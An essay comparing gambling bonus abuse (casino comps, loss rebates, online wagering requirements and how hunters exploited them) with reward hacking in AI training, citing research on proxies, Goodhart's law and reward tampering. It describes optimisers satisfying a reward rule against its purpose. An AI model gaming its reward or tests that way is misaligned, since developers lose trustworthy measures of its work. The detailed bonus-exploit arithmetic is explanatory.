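# Bonus abuse in gambling and what it shows about specifying rewards for AI

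## How a betting promotion specifies a reward

Bonus abuse is the gambling industry's name for collecting promotional payments in ways that the company paying them did not intend. Casinos and bookmakers, here called operators, have for decades paid customers to sign up, deposit and bet. Some customers, called bonus hunters, are interested only in these payments. They work out what an offer is worth, do the least that earns it, and leave with the money. When operators rewrite their offers in response, bonus hunters study the new terms closely.

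AI developers have a similar problem. Much of modern AI training consists of scoring a system's behaviour and adjusting the system to score higher, and systems often reach high scores in ways their developers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In both settings, the rule for giving rewards captures only part of what its writer wanted. Gambling operators have been fixing such rules for a long time with their own money at stake, so their record is a reasonable place to look for evidence about which fixes keep working.

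### What the operator wants and what the offer pays for

Betting operators use promotions to acquire customers. Fortune (2020) reported an estimate by Chris Grove, of the research firm Eilers & Krejcik Gaming, that American sportsbooks were generally paying several hundred dollars to acquire each customer. They hoped for a lifetime value of more than a thousand dollars. Lifetime value is roughly what the operator keeps from a customer over all their years of betting.

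An operator can't pay directly for a customer who stays, because when someone opens an account nobody knows how long they will stay. It has to pay instead for something it can see within days, such as a deposit, a first bet or a certain amount staked. The operator assumes that most people who do these things will go on to become lasting customers.

Some evidence suggests that they do. *Exploring consumer journeys using gambling promotional offers and incentives* (2023), a report for Britain's Gambling Commission, surveyed 1,002 adults who had recently gambled online. Nine in ten had received an offer in the previous four weeks, and 76% of those had used one. In follow-up research, 27 regular users of offers said they rarely cashed out their winnings and instead put them into further bets, often without a promotion attached. This small group cannot represent gamblers in general, but they described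 the behaviour that promotions are meant to produce.

Promotions can also fail without any abuse. In February 2026 Flutter, the world's largest online betting company, forecast profits far below analysts' expectations. The Irish Times' *Betting giant Flutter forecasts 2026 profit far below estimates on US challenges* (2026) attributes this to trouble in its American market, made worse by promotions and bonuses that had misfired. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* describes extravagant perks for people who are losing large sums, which suggests that these are the customers operators most want to keep.

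### House edge, expected value and turnover

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. A single-zero roulette wheel has 37 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and a green zero. A £1 bet on red wins £1 on 18 of them and loses £1 on the other 19, so the average result is (18 − 19)/37 of a pound, a loss of about 2.7p. The house edge is therefore about 2.7%. The bet's expected value is about −2.7p, which is the average result per bet that a player would approach over many repetitions.

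Turnover is the total amount staked, including money that a player wins and stakes again. A player who deposits £300 and bets £10 on red a hundred times has a turnover of £1,000. The expected loss depends on the turnover, not the deposit, so here it is 2.7% of £1,000, or £27.

Now suppose an operator pays £50 to any new customer who stakes £1,000. (Conditions of this kind, when the customer must meet them before withdrawing a bonus, go by the name of wagering requirements.) The expected value of taking the offer and then leaving is

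bonus − (house edge × turnover) = £50 − (0.027 × £1,000) = £23.

A hunter who stops there leaves the operator £23 worse off on average. The result of any single offer depends mostly on luck, since the standard deviation over a hundred £10 spins is about £100. Over a hundred such offers, the expected profit is £2,300 and the standard deviation only about £1,000. Hunters therefore have a strong reason to want more offers than one person can get.

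Another customer never notices the bonus, stakes £900 in the qualifying period, earns nothing extra, and carries on at £900 a month for a year. The operator can expect to keep about £292. So the offer pays nothing to this profitable customer and £50 to the customer who costs the operator money.

Any cash the customer gains is cash the operator loses, so customers who care only about cash are bad for business. Promotions make commercial sense because most people who take them also want to gamble, or misjudge what gambling will cost them. An offer with many loopholes can still make a profit, provided that few of the people who take it look for the loopholes.

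### Three things called bonus abuse

The industry uses "bonus abuse" loosely. Sumsub (2025), a company that sells fraud prevention, attributed 63.8% of online gambling fraud to bonus abuse, but noted that legitimate customers engage in it as well as criminals. The figure may therefore combine conduct that a court would punish with conduct that an operator merely dislikes, which would make it a poor measure of crime. Three kinds of bonus abuse need to be distinguished.

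One is skilled play within the terms. The hunter opens a single account in their own name, meets every condition and withdraws the proceeds. The roulette example is of this kind, and so is matched betting, in which the customer covers every outcome of a bet and keeps the promotion's value whatever happens. The operator may close the account afterwards, but the customer hasn't lied or broken any rule.

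Another is breach of the terms, especially multi-accounting, where one person or group collects the same offer through several accounts. People do this because sign-up offers run out. Some of the people the Gambling Commission interviewed had already joined every gambling site they knew of. In what the regulator called extreme cases, people had used the details of friends or relatives to open more accounts. The Commission's *Managing criminal risk* tells operators that their identity checks should help to prevent this.

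The last is fraud with stolen identities. In February 2026 a federal grand jury in Connecticut indicted two men on 45 counts of fraud, identity theft and money laundering. According to the IRS's *Glastonbury men charged with using thousands of stolen identities to defraud FanDuel* (2026), prosecutors allege that the men bought personal details on the darknet and Telegram, then used background-check websites to find answers to the operators' verification questions. The indictment alleges about 3,000 victims and about $3 million in profit since 2021, or roughly $1,000 per identity. Both men are presumed innocent.

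Breach and fraud are not always easy to tell apart. The Gambling Commission's *Emerging money laundering and terrorist financing risks from April 2025* (2025) describes companies that offer people money for their identity documents and then open large numbers of gambling accounts in their names. These people have agreed to at least some of this, though some report that they never received the promised money. The operator does not know who is betting. The regulator's concerns include unlicensed betting intermediaries, mule accounts and the resale of the documents.

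Only play within the terms is a pure case of exploiting a specified reward, because the customer satisfies the rule as written and the operator pays for something it did not want. When people use multiple accounts or stolen identities, the written rule may be sound. "One bonus per new customer" fails because somebody has lied about who the customer is, and the remedy is better checking, not better wording. These cases show how well operators enforce their rules, but much less about whether anyone can write a rule without gaps.

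### The comparison with AI training

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action by means of a policy, which is its rule for turning situations into actions. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

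V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where R is the reward function, s and a are the situation and the action at each step, and E stands for the expected value, in the same sense as at the roulette table. In training, the system tries things, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When a language model learns to write software, the score often comes from a verifier, a program that runs tests on the finished code and awards the reward if they pass.

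The reward function has the same weakness as the betting offer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which developers cannot observe, from the proxy that training maximises. As Wang and colleagues point out, a verifier rewards a checkable final answer and ignores how the model got there, even though verifiers look like the safest sort of proxy because a test either passes or fails.

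Reward hacking means earning a high score under the reward function in a way its designer did not intend. In a much-cited case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes this example and gives the first formal definition. Under that definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. The bonus hunter and the roulette regular follow such a pair of policies. The definition requires only that the two rankings can conflict, so an offer can be hackable for years before anybody takes advantage of it.

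The possibility becomes a loss when people start betting for the sake of the bonus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential account, traced some reward hacking to Goodhart's law. In these cases, a designer picks a measure that seems to correlate closely with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down once something optimises the measure hard. Staking £1,000 may be a decent sign of a lasting customer as long as nobody does it just to get the bonus, but it becomes a much worse sign once word spreads that the bonus can be profitable.

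The comparison treats an offer's terms as a reward function and bonus hunters as optimizers working against it. An exploit is a way to collect a reward that goes against the reward's purpose. A patch is a rule change meant to stop an exploit, such as an operator's revised terms. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same comparison. It describes regulations as similar to reward functions because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often specify their purpose only partly.

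Although the two problems have a similar form, similar repairs may not work for both, partly because an AI developer can retrain the system itself, whereas a casino cannot retrain its customers. The distinction between exploiting a rule and deceiving whoever applies it also exists in AI. Researchers use the term reward tampering when an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering as well. The boundary is similarly imprecise in gambling, where an operator can ban second accounts in its terms but still has to detect them.

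### Four tests of a patch

Suppose the operator in the roulette example notices its losses and raises the required turnover from £1,000 to £2,500. Whether this change counts as a success depends on four questions.

The exploit no longer makes money at roulette. The expected cost of earning the £50 rises to £67.50, so a hunter who repeats the old play now loses £17.50 on average. AI researchers should also check whether an exploit survives the fix. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, says that reports of reward hacking should state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is removed.

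**Did it return in another form?** If the offer also covers a game with a house edge of 0.5%, staking £2,500 there costs £12.50 and leaves a profit of £37.50. That is more than the roulette play paid, so hunters who had never looked for such a game now have a reason to. An operator that kept monitoring only its roulette tables would miss this and count the change as a success.

The patch made the bonus worse for ordinary customers. Somebody who plays roulette for fun must now expect to lose £67.50 to get it, up from £27 under the old terms. Betting requirements cause other problems too. One man told the Gambling Commission's researchers that he found himself up until the middle of the night finishing the spins he needed. Others misunderstood which games counted, or how long they had, and later found they were ineligible for the reward. An operator can always stop bonus hunters by making an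 offer worthless to everyone, but doing so also gives up the promotion.

A patch to a promotion's terms may work in its first month and fail years later, when a new product makes the bonus profitable to exploit again or the operator relaxes the terms to compete with a more generous offer. A clause can also go unchallenged for a decade because bonus hunters have found easier money elsewhere, so a patch counts as lasting only if it held while people were still trying to get around it.

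## Casino comps and loss rebates, 1970s to 2012

Long before online betting, casinos gave regular gamblers free drinks, meals, hotel rooms and flights, which the trade calls comps, short for complimentaries. Comps should be much easier to price than sign-up bonuses, because they reward gambling that the casino can watch as it happens, while a sign-up bonus pays for a customer the operator hopes to keep.

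Casinos took some time to find the right thing to measure. Hannum and Cabot (2005), in *Casino Math*, a textbook for casino managers, recount that executives at first gave comps at their own discretion, and some traded them for personal benefit. When organised gambling trips called junkets became popular, casinos offered free rooms and airfare to anyone who put money on deposit, and some of these guests did not gamble at all. Casinos then required guests to draw a set amount of credit for chips, assuming the house would keep perhaps 15% of it. But the share a casino keeps depends heavily on how long guests play.

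The measure that replaced these is the customer's expected loss:

comp = c × (average bet × bets per hour × hours × house edge),

where c is the share that the casino gives back. Hannum and Cabot put c at 20% to 50% in Las Vegas. Jim Kilby, a casino consultant, gave 40% as typical in TribLIVE's *Discount deals aren't good for casinos, consultant says*. Someone who bets $100 a hand at blackjack for eight hours, at 70 hands an hour and a house edge of 2%, has an expected loss of $1,120. At c = 20% that earns $224 in comps, about what a free room with food and drink costs the casino.

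Comps look safe because they rise in proportion to the customer's expected loss. A fixed bonus can be worth more than it costs to earn, but comps return only 20 or 40 cents of each dollar of expected loss, so customers can't expect to profit however much they play. This reasoning depends on the casino knowing the customer's real expected loss.

### Inflating the recorded bet

A casino knows how much a slot machine customer bets because the customer inserts a card and the machine counts every coin. At a card table, a supervisor looks over from time to time, estimates the average bet and notes the hours played. Max Rubin's book *Comp City*, a guide to free gambling holidays, taught readers to exploit this method. They could bet heavily while the supervisor was watching and lightly afterwards, take frequent breaks, and choose full tables, where the dealer deals fewer hands an hour. Hannum and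 Cabot warn managers about the same tactics, and about players who hide chips so that they seem to be losing fast.

The textbook also shows how far the estimate can be off even when nobody is deceiving anyone. Two customers each bet $100 a hand. One plays well for eight hours at a table with five friends, getting only 50 hands an hour at a house edge of 0.6%, so his expected loss is $240. The other plays badly and alone for six hours, getting 200 hands an hour at an edge of 3%, so his expected loss is $3,600. A casino that assumes 90 hands an hour and a 2% edge for everybody will estimate the good player's expected loss at $1,440 and the bad player's at $1,080. At c = 40%, the good player collects $576 in comps, more than twice his actual expected loss. Even at 20%, he collects $288, which is still more than he expects to lose.

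Hiding chips is the casino equivalent of reward tampering, but choosing a slow table is not, because the good player really did sit there for eight hours. The fault is that the casino used averages for speed of play and skill instead of measuring them.

Casinos could have fixed this by recording every bet, and some assigned an employee to do so for their biggest customers. Hannum and Cabot explain that managers judged full tracking of everyone else would cost more than the errors did. Paying in kind also helps limit the losses, because a seat at a half-empty show costs the casino almost nothing and a comp hunter can use only so many hotel rooms. New Jersey's casinos gave away $582 million in comps in the first half of 2000, so they evidently thought the system worth keeping despite its losses.

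### Card counting in Atlantic City

A casino's simplest response to a customer who beats it is to ask them to leave. New Jersey's casinos lost that option in a dispute over card counting, which exploits the rules of blackjack rather than a promotion.

In blackjack, the player and the dealer each try to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. Dealt cards stay out of play until the next shuffle, so the odds change as the pack shrinks, and a pack rich in high cards favours the player. Card counters track the dealt cards and raise their bets when the odds favour them.

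Ken Uston, a well-known teacher of card counting, began playing at the Resorts International casino in Atlantic City in November 1978. Resorts left him alone at first, apparently because the existing rules gave counters little advantage. On 5 January 1979, a new rule from the state's Casino Control Commission restricted reshuffling and greatly improved counters' odds. Resorts barred Uston on 30 January. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc* (1982) that only the Commission could decide how people may play licensed games, so the casino had no right to exclude him for counting. The court did not decide whether the Commission itself could ban counters.

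Resorts had conceded that different rules could virtually eliminate the card counter's advantage, but those rules would slow the game and reduce what the casino earned from every player. Barring Uston would have let the casino keep the faster, more profitable game for customers who lost money.

The court left the ban in place for another 90 days, until 3 August 1982. An amended shuffling rule took effect on 2 August, and a later version of the New Jersey Casino Control Commission's rule allows a casino to reshuffle after any round. Casinos also made counting less useful by adding decks and shuffling with more cards still undealt. Ordinary players bear some of the cost of such changes. Hannum and Cabot put the house edge against a competent player at 0.32% with two decks and 0.54% with six, so moving from two to six raises the expected cost of a hand by about 70% for players who don't count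 cards.

Some casinos again let counters stay but treated them differently. TropWorld lowered the betting limit of Anthony Campione, a professional player, and held him to one hand at a time, although other players faced no such limits in practice, according to Stavin in *Campione v. Adamar of New Jersey, Inc*. According to Gambling and the Law's *Casino Countermeasures*, a Nevada casino that spots a counter asks them to leave, while a New Jersey casino shuffles early. The changes did not end counting. When players sued Atlantic City casinos over these countermeasures, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that all but six of the 60 individuals had learned to count cards.

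### Rebates on actual losses

A loss rebate returns part of what a gambler actually lost. It resembles a comp paid in cash, but a comp is based on expected loss, which grows steadily with play, while actual loss depends mostly on luck. A casino that offers a rebate refunds part of the gambler's losses but takes no share of the winnings.

Rebates began as a way of collecting debts. *Expected Win* (Singh and Cardno, 2010) dates them to the late 1970s, when some high rollers ran up debts of more than a million dollars and left them unpaid for long periods. According to *The Real Cost of Discounting Table Game Loss* (Zender, 2012), a casino would take 5% or 10% off a debt that was 90 days late because it preferred some money now to a larger sum that might never arrive. In the late 1980s, casinos started promising the discount in advance to attract the biggest gamblers. These gamblers knew about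 the discount before they played, so it could affect when they stopped.

In *Player Loss* (1993), Andrew MacDonald, a manager at the Adelaide Casino, showed that a rebate on losses can cost a casino more than it expects to win. His example was a 10% rebate on losses in an even-money game with a house edge of 1.25%. If the gambler plays one hand and settles, the hand loses about half the time, so the rebate returns about 5% of the stake on average. That is about four times the casino's expected win. If the gambler plays for a very long time, a loss becomes almost certain and the rebate costs only 10% of the expected win.

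The value to somebody who chooses when to stop is easy to derive. Take a fair game, with no house edge, and a gambler who quits on being up W or down L. A fair game has an average result of zero, so the chance p of finishing ahead must satisfy pW = (1 − p)L. That gives p = L / (W + L), and a chance of W / (W + L) of finishing behind. A rebate at rate r pays rL after a loss and nothing after a win, so its expected value is

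r × L × W / (W + L).

With r = 20% and both limits at $500,000, the rebate is worth $50,000 a session. At $100,000 a hand, each limit is five bets away, and a gambler playing an even-money game needs 5 × 5 = 25 bets on average to reach one or the other. A house edge of 0.26% on that $2.5 million of turnover costs $6,500, leaving the gambler about $43,500 ahead on average.

### Don Johnson's terms

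Don Johnson, who ran a company that placed computer-assisted bets on horse races, obtained terms close to these in Atlantic City. Between December 2010 and April 2011 he won about $15 million at blackjack: over $4 million from Caesars, $5 million from the Borgata and $5.8 million from the Tropicana. Mark Bowden's Atlantic article *The Man Who Broke Atlantic City* (2012) describes the Tropicana deal, which let Johnson bet $100,000 a hand and gave him a 20% discount once his losses reached $500,000. He also negotiated the rules of the game, including a hand-shuffled six-deck shoe and the right to split and double on up to four hands, until by his own calculation the house edge was a quarter of 1%. He told Bowden that at $500,000 down he would stop and owe only $400,000.

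He kept playing after he was $500,000 up, and the formula shows why. If L stays at $500,000 and W rises to $1.5 million, the rebate's value grows from $50,000 to $75,000 a session. The average session then lasts 75 bets and the house edge costs him $19,500, but he is still $12,000 better off on average than if he stopped at $500,000.

*Examining a Gambler's Claims* (2014), a note in the statistics magazine Chance, questioned whether Johnson could have won so much. It assumed that he quit after losing $500,000 or playing 720 hands, and valued his advantage at about $41,000 a day. A reader who had published on loss rebates replied that it was better to quit only when up $2.4 million or down $2.6 million. In simulations, that strategy was worth about $125,000 a day over some 480 hands. The formula above gives almost the same answer, since the rebate of $249,600 minus the house edge of about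 $126,000 on 480 hands is a little over $123,000.

That comes to $5 million, not $15 million, over the 40 days of play that the note assumed. The reader explained the difference by adding $50,000 a day that casinos gave Johnson for turning up and at least $200,000 a day from dealers' mistakes. The estimate for mistakes is more than half of the daily total and rests on Johnson's own account in a conference talk. Luck could also explain the difference. With limits that wide, the standard deviation over 40 sessions is about $14 million, so a win of $15 million would be unremarkable for someone who expected to win $5 million. Johnson told TribLIVE, "A lot of it had to do with luck." His terms gave him an advantage, but his winnings are poor evidence of how large it was.

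### Measuring over a longer period

The Borgata had once given Johnson a "lifetime discount", which was much harder to exploit because his earlier wins counted against his later losses. After a winning trip, he had to lose all his winnings and then another $500,000 before the discount applied.

Suppose he plays two of the $500,000 sessions described above. If the casino settles after each session, the rebates are worth $100,000 in total on average. If it settles once at the end, a win and a loss cancel out, so it owes a rebate only when he loses both. That happens a quarter of the time and costs the casino $200,000, so the average rebate is $50,000. The table continues the calculation, treating the game as fair when calculating the rebate and accounting for the house edge separately.

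| Sessions settled together | Expected rebate | Cost of the house edge | Gambler's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $6,500 | $43,500 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $13,000 | $37,000 |
| 10 | $123,000 | $65,000 | $58,000 |
| 40 | $251,000 | $260,000 | about zero |

The same 40 sessions would be worth $1.74 million to the gambler if the casino settled each one separately. When sessions are settled together, wins and losses offset each other, so the expected rebate grows only with the square root of the number of sessions, while the cost of the house edge grows in direct proportion. But it can take a great deal of play for this to protect the casino. MacDonald calculated that, at an edge of 1.2%, a casino wanting to return half of a gambler's expected loss could refund just 1.186% of the actual loss after a single hand, and could refund half of it only after about 62,500 hands.

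A gambler can also increase a rebate's value by choosing a game with larger swings. Zender calculated the cost of a 10% discount on losses of $100,000 or more for a customer betting $5,000 a hand over 700 hands. The discount cost the casino 13% of its expected win at baccarat and 40% at blackjack against a skilled player. At craps, a dice game, customers can add "odds" bets, which carry no house edge but are very volatile. With the largest odds bets Zender considered, the discount cost 152% of the expected win, so the customer had the advantage. Sticky bonuses at online casinos later rewarded risk in a similar way.

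Ignorance of the mathematics only partly explains the deals of 2010. MacDonald had published his warning 17 years earlier, and Singh and Cardno repeated it that January, writing that some casinos offered rebates without proper analysis. The Tropicana's chief executive told Bowden that his casino used an elaborate model to set its discounts. But Atlantic City's gambling revenue had fallen from $5.2 billion in 2006 to $3.3 billion in 2011, and casinos were competing hard for the few people who bet on this scale. The Borgata's lifetime discount was an effective safeguard, but Johnson recalled telling the casino that it was the reason he stayed away. An executive asked, "Well, what if we change that?", and offered to settle trip by trip to win his business. Caesars and the Tropicana then offered similar terms.

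All three casinos ended the exploit by acting against Johnson. The Tropicana withdrew his deal, the Borgata cut him off, and at Caesars the dealer refused to refill the chip tray. Johnson told TribLIVE that Caesars had banned him from its 52 casinos and that some of them still made discount deals with other people. Online bookmakers later excluded or restricted winning customers on a much larger scale. Kilby, who had argued against loss discounts for more than ten years, called them "rampant" in 2011. He advised casinos at least never to give a player the edge, but said he could not persuade them to do even that.

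### Revel's refund for everyone

Two years later, the Revel casino in Atlantic City offered ordinary slot players a refund of all their losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Revel's new marketing approach* (2013) reported that the casino had emerged from bankruptcy in May. For all of July, it promised to refund slot losses of more than $100 under the slogan "You Can't Lose".

Refunding losses in cash would have been ruinous for the casino. A gambler who stopped at $1,000 up or $1,000 down on a fair machine would gain $500 on average from a full refund. Slot machines have a substantial house edge, but a hunter could still have profited by making large bets and leaving early. TribLIVE's *Go for broke strategy can work with loss rebate offer*, about a smaller promotion at a Pennsylvania casino, advised players to aim either to lose everything or to "hit something big".

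Revel's conditions made its offer much less generous. Consumerist's *Casino's "You Can't Lose" Refund Promotion Is Really Just Meant To Keep You Gambling* (2013) found in the small print that Revel totalled each customer's wins and losses over the month, capped refunds at $100,000 and paid them as free slot play over 20 weeks. According to WHYY's *NY couple sues Revel over slots promotion*, each week's credit was 5% of the loss, and customers forfeited it if they did not come in to use it that week. Somebody who had lost $1,000 therefore had to visit every week for 20 weeks to collect the full refund in $50 credits, so the refund depended on the return visits Revel wanted.

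Revel's revenue rose by more than 33% that July to nearly $23.4 million, its best month so far, while revenue across the city's casinos fell 3.6% from a year earlier, according to CBS News' *NJ Casino Revenues Down 3.6 Percent in July*. Revel's July revenue does not show whether the promotion made money, because the refunds did not start until August. Nicholas and Margaret Peragine, the couple in WHYY's report, had each lost $1,000, according to Melwert's *NY Couple Sues Atlantic City Casino Over Slots Advertising*. They argued that the advertisements had misled them by leaving out the restrictions or printing them too small to read. Those same restrictions kept bonus hunters from profiting easily from the offer.

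## Online deposit bonuses and their terms, late 1990s to 2010s

Online casinos couldn't offer free rooms or meals, so they competed for customers by offering money. The standard offer was the deposit bonus, in which the casino added its own money to a customer's deposit, often doubling it. The sums were much smaller than Don Johnson's rebates, but anybody with a credit card could claim them, and a bonus hunter who had used up one casino's offer could move to another. Miller (2019), in *Taking Advantage of Deposit Bonuses*, recalled that online poker sites paid very generous bonuses in the early 2000s, when they were spending heavily to attract beginners. He wrote that a very substantial part of professional gamblers' winnings comes from operators' marketing budgets.

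Over the following years, operators kept adding conditions. These are easiest to understand in the order of the exploits they were meant to stop, although casinos did not all adopt them in that order and many offers combined several.

### Bonuses with few conditions

If a bonus has no conditions, a bonus hunter can collect it without gambling. The hunter deposits £100, receives another £100 and withdraws £200, for a risk-free profit of £100. The casino has spent £100 on an account that nobody will use again.

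Some early offers came close to this. The financial writer Andrew Tobias (2000), in *More Free Money*, published a letter from a reader, Elizabeth Seger, about an online casino that was adding 35% to deposits. In her example, a deposit of $1,000 became $1,350, which she split evenly between the two sides of a few football games. One side had to win unless the game was tied, and the casino kept 9% of the winnings. That left her with

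$675 + (0.91 × $675) = $1,289.25.

After subtracting her deposit and a $30 credit card fee, she was $259.25 ahead. The casino set no limit on the size of the deposit, so someone who put in $10,000 could have made ten times as much.

Seger's letter doesn't mention a minimum amount of betting, but the casino presumably required some, because she would have made $320 by withdrawing the money immediately. The betting cost her $60.75, against a bonus of $350. Tobias had not tried the scheme and feared that some people would lose their money if the casino failed, which was a bigger danger than the betting itself.

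Casinos could also refuse to pay. *Golden Palace* (Online Casino Tips, 2004), a review of one of the older online casinos, reports that the casino locked out bonus hunters in 2000 and kept their deposits and winnings, although its terms apparently gave it no right to. The reviewer, who had worked for another online casino, thought casinos could lock out hunters, but only after paying them what they were owed. By July 2000, after this and other complaints, Golden Palace was offering $50 with no deposit to win back the customers who had left. Confiscation stops an exploit, but ordinary customers also avoid a casino that might not pay. Conditions they can read in advance are less likely to drive them away.

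### Wagering requirements

The main condition was the wagering requirement. For a bonus B, a required turnover of k times B and a house edge of h, the calculation from the earlier roulette example gives a value of

B − khB = B(1 − kh).

A customer who takes a £100 bonus with a wagering requirement of 30 times the bonus must bet £3,000. Blackjack has a house edge of about 0.5% against somebody who plays every hand correctly, so the expected loss on those bets is £15 and the bonus is worth £85. On a slot machine with an edge of 5%, the expected loss is £150, or £50 after counting the bonus. In the Las Vegas Sun in August 2006, Jeff Haney described a typical blackjack offer with the same figures in dollars.

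The bonus breaks even when k = 1/h, which is 20 at the slot machine, 37 at single-zero roulette and 200 at blackjack, so no single multiple works for all three. If a casino based the multiple on the average edge across its games, blackjack players would still profit. Casino-on-Net's *Features*, a web page archived in July 2004, advertised an average payout of 97.94%, which means an average edge of 2.06% and a break-even multiple of about 49. At 49 times, a customer who loses at the average rate gains nothing from a £100 bonus, but a blackjack player makes £75.50. Atlantic City casinos had made a similar mistake by calculating comps from average speed and skill.

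Raising the multiple to 200 would stop the blackjack player too, but a slots player would then have to stake £20,000, and lose £1,000 on average, to earn £100. Hardly anyone who understood such an offer would want it. Britain has since limited wagering requirements to ten times the bonus.

Casinos also made their multiples hard to compare, because many applied them to the deposit and the bonus together. If the stated multiple is m and the deposit is D, the multiple that matters is

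k = m(D + B)/B.

Online Casino Tips' *Piggs Peak* (2004) describes a casino that required customers to stake 15 times the sum of their deposit and bonus. Under one offer, a customer who deposited $30 received $50 and had to stake 15 × $80 = $1,200, or 24 times the bonus. Another offer added 30% to a first deposit, so a customer who deposited $1,000 received $300 and had to stake $19,500, or 65 times the bonus. The second offer was far more expensive to complete, though the stated requirement was the same. At a house edge of 5%, the customer would lose $975 on average to earn the $300.

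### Low-edge games and opposite bets

Once casinos required turnover, hunters looked for the cheapest way to produce it. A blog post, *Recommended Minimum Bet Size for Casino Bonuses* (2004), worked through an offer from a casino called StarLuck, which doubled a $100 deposit and required $1,600 of betting. Playing blackjack, the customer could expect to make about $90. The size of each bet made almost no difference to that figure but a large difference to the risk:

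| Bet per hand | Standard deviation of the result | Chance of going broke first |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $45 | under 0.01% |
| $2 | $65 | about 0.5% |
| $3 | $80 | about 2% |
| $5 | $96 | about 4% |

A beginner betting $1 a hand needed five to eight hours to finish, and so earned $11 to $18 an hour. Betting $5 cut the time to little more than an hour. The post still recommended $1 bets to beginners, so that they could build up money safely before trying larger bonuses. Its figures imply that a player betting $5 would lose money only about one time in six, though it described a loss as just as likely as a profit. Players also needed to stop once they had met the turnover requirement. One reader commented that StarLuck's count of the remaining turnover ran a day late, and that they had bet $5,000 more than required and lost everything.

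Some hunters adjusted their play to the terms in much finer detail. Snyder (2005), in *Optimal Blackjack Strategy with a Wagering Requirement*, showed that a wagering requirement slightly changes the best way to play blackjack. In his example, a player who must still stake $200 bets $100 in a four-deck game and has a total of nine against the dealer's two. The player can double down, which means doubling the stake and taking exactly one more card, for an average gain of $7.45. Taking a card without doubling gains $7.85 on average, so it is normally better. But a player who does not double must still stake another $100, and that extra hand costs 50 cents on average, which reduces the gain to $7.35. Doubling down is then better by ten cents. Snyder called the benefit of these adjustments negligible.

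Opposite betting reduced the risk much more. At roulette, a customer can put £10 on red and £10 on black. The two bets cancel out on 36 of the wheel's 37 pockets, and both lose on the green zero. The average loss per pair is 54p, or 2.7% of turnover, the same rate as for any other roulette bet, but the results vary far less. For £1,000 of turnover, replacing 100 separate £10 bets with 50 opposite pairs cuts the standard deviation from about £100 to about £23.

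Betting on both sides means that a hunter who expects to make £23 from a £50 bonus no longer needs dozens of offers before luck evens out. Seger had used the same method on football games. To the casino, such a customer has met the turnover requirement while hardly gambling.

### Excluded games

Operators responded by excluding the games that hunters preferred, though their lists varied. Piggs Peak excluded baccarat, sic bo (a dice game), red dog, craps, and every version of blackjack, poker and roulette, which left only slots and keno (a type of lottery). Online Casino Tips' *Roxy Palace* (2005) quotes a similar list, also leaving only these two. Golden Palace barred craps, roulette, baccarat and sic bo but not, according to the review, blackjack. All four barred games let customers bet on opposite outcomes at once, which suggests that the casino was more worried about opposite betting than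 about a low house edge.

Haney reported that by August 2006 most online casinos prohibited blackjack with any sort of bonus, and declared the golden age of bonus hunting over. The change was gradual. In November 2004, Online Casino Tips reviewed Piggs Peak's long list of exclusions, but a month later StarLuck still let customers meet its bonus requirement at blackjack. While such offers remained, hunters mostly responded to an exclusion at one casino by moving to another.

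Exclusion lists also differed in what they prohibited. Golden Palace warned that customers who played a barred game before meeting the requirement could lose their winnings and their account. Roxy Palace allowed bonus money on excluded games but did not count those bets towards the requirement. This left a gap, because a player could bet the bonus on an excluded game and then meet the requirement on other games.

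Roxy Palace doubled a $50 deposit and required $900 of turnover, nine times the deposit and bonus together. On slots with a 5% edge, this costs $45 and leaves the customer only $5 ahead. But a hunter could first take the $100 balance to blackjack and bet heavily until it either reached $1,000 or ran out. Ignoring blackjack's small edge, the chance of reaching $1,000 is one in ten. The hunter would then complete the $900 on slots and have about $955 left. The expected profit is

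(0.1 × $955) − $50 = $45.50,

the same as if blackjack had counted in full. The slots requirement is expensive only for someone who still has money when they get to it, and in this plan the hunter usually doesn't.

### A condition that covers every game

Instead of excluding a game entirely, an operator can count only part of each stake. This part is the game's weighting, w. If blackjack has a weighting of 10%, a £10 bet counts as £1 towards the requirement. The customer's real turnover rises from kB to kB/w, and the bonus is worth

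B(1 − kh/w).

For a customer who completes the requirement, the profit disappears when

kh/w ≥ 1, or equivalently w ≤ kh.

An operator that sets weightings this way can cover every game without guessing which one hunters will try next, as long as it knows each game's house edge. Excluding a game gives it a weighting of zero, which also meets the condition. But a game that nobody thought to exclude counts in full, however low its edge. A casino can avoid this problem by listing only the games that count, as long as each has an edge of at least 1/k.

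Bet88's *Bonus Abuse and Bonus Hunting Explained*, an undated web guide, gives ranges for typical weightings. These are a gambling site's rough figures, but they are enough to show how the condition works. The table applies them to a £100 bonus with a 30-times wagering requirement. Its last column uses the most generous weighting in each range.

| Game | House edge | Highest weighting that removes the profit | Typical weighting | Value of the bonus |
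|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots, high edge | 5% | 100% | 100% | −£50 |
| Slots, low edge | 2% | 60% | 100% | +£40 |
| Roulette | 2.7% | 81% | 10–50% | −£62 |
| Baccarat | 1.06% | 32% | 5–15% | −£112 |
| Blackjack | 0.5% | 15% | 5–20% | +£25 |
| Video poker | 0.5% | 15% | 10–25% | +£40 |

The typical weightings are stricter than necessary for roulette and baccarat but can be too loose for blackjack and video poker. The problem is easiest to overlook with slots, which operators tend to count in full because most have a high house edge. But the guide lists slots with edges as low as 2%, and a bonus hunter who finds one can expect to make £40 without playing a restricted game.

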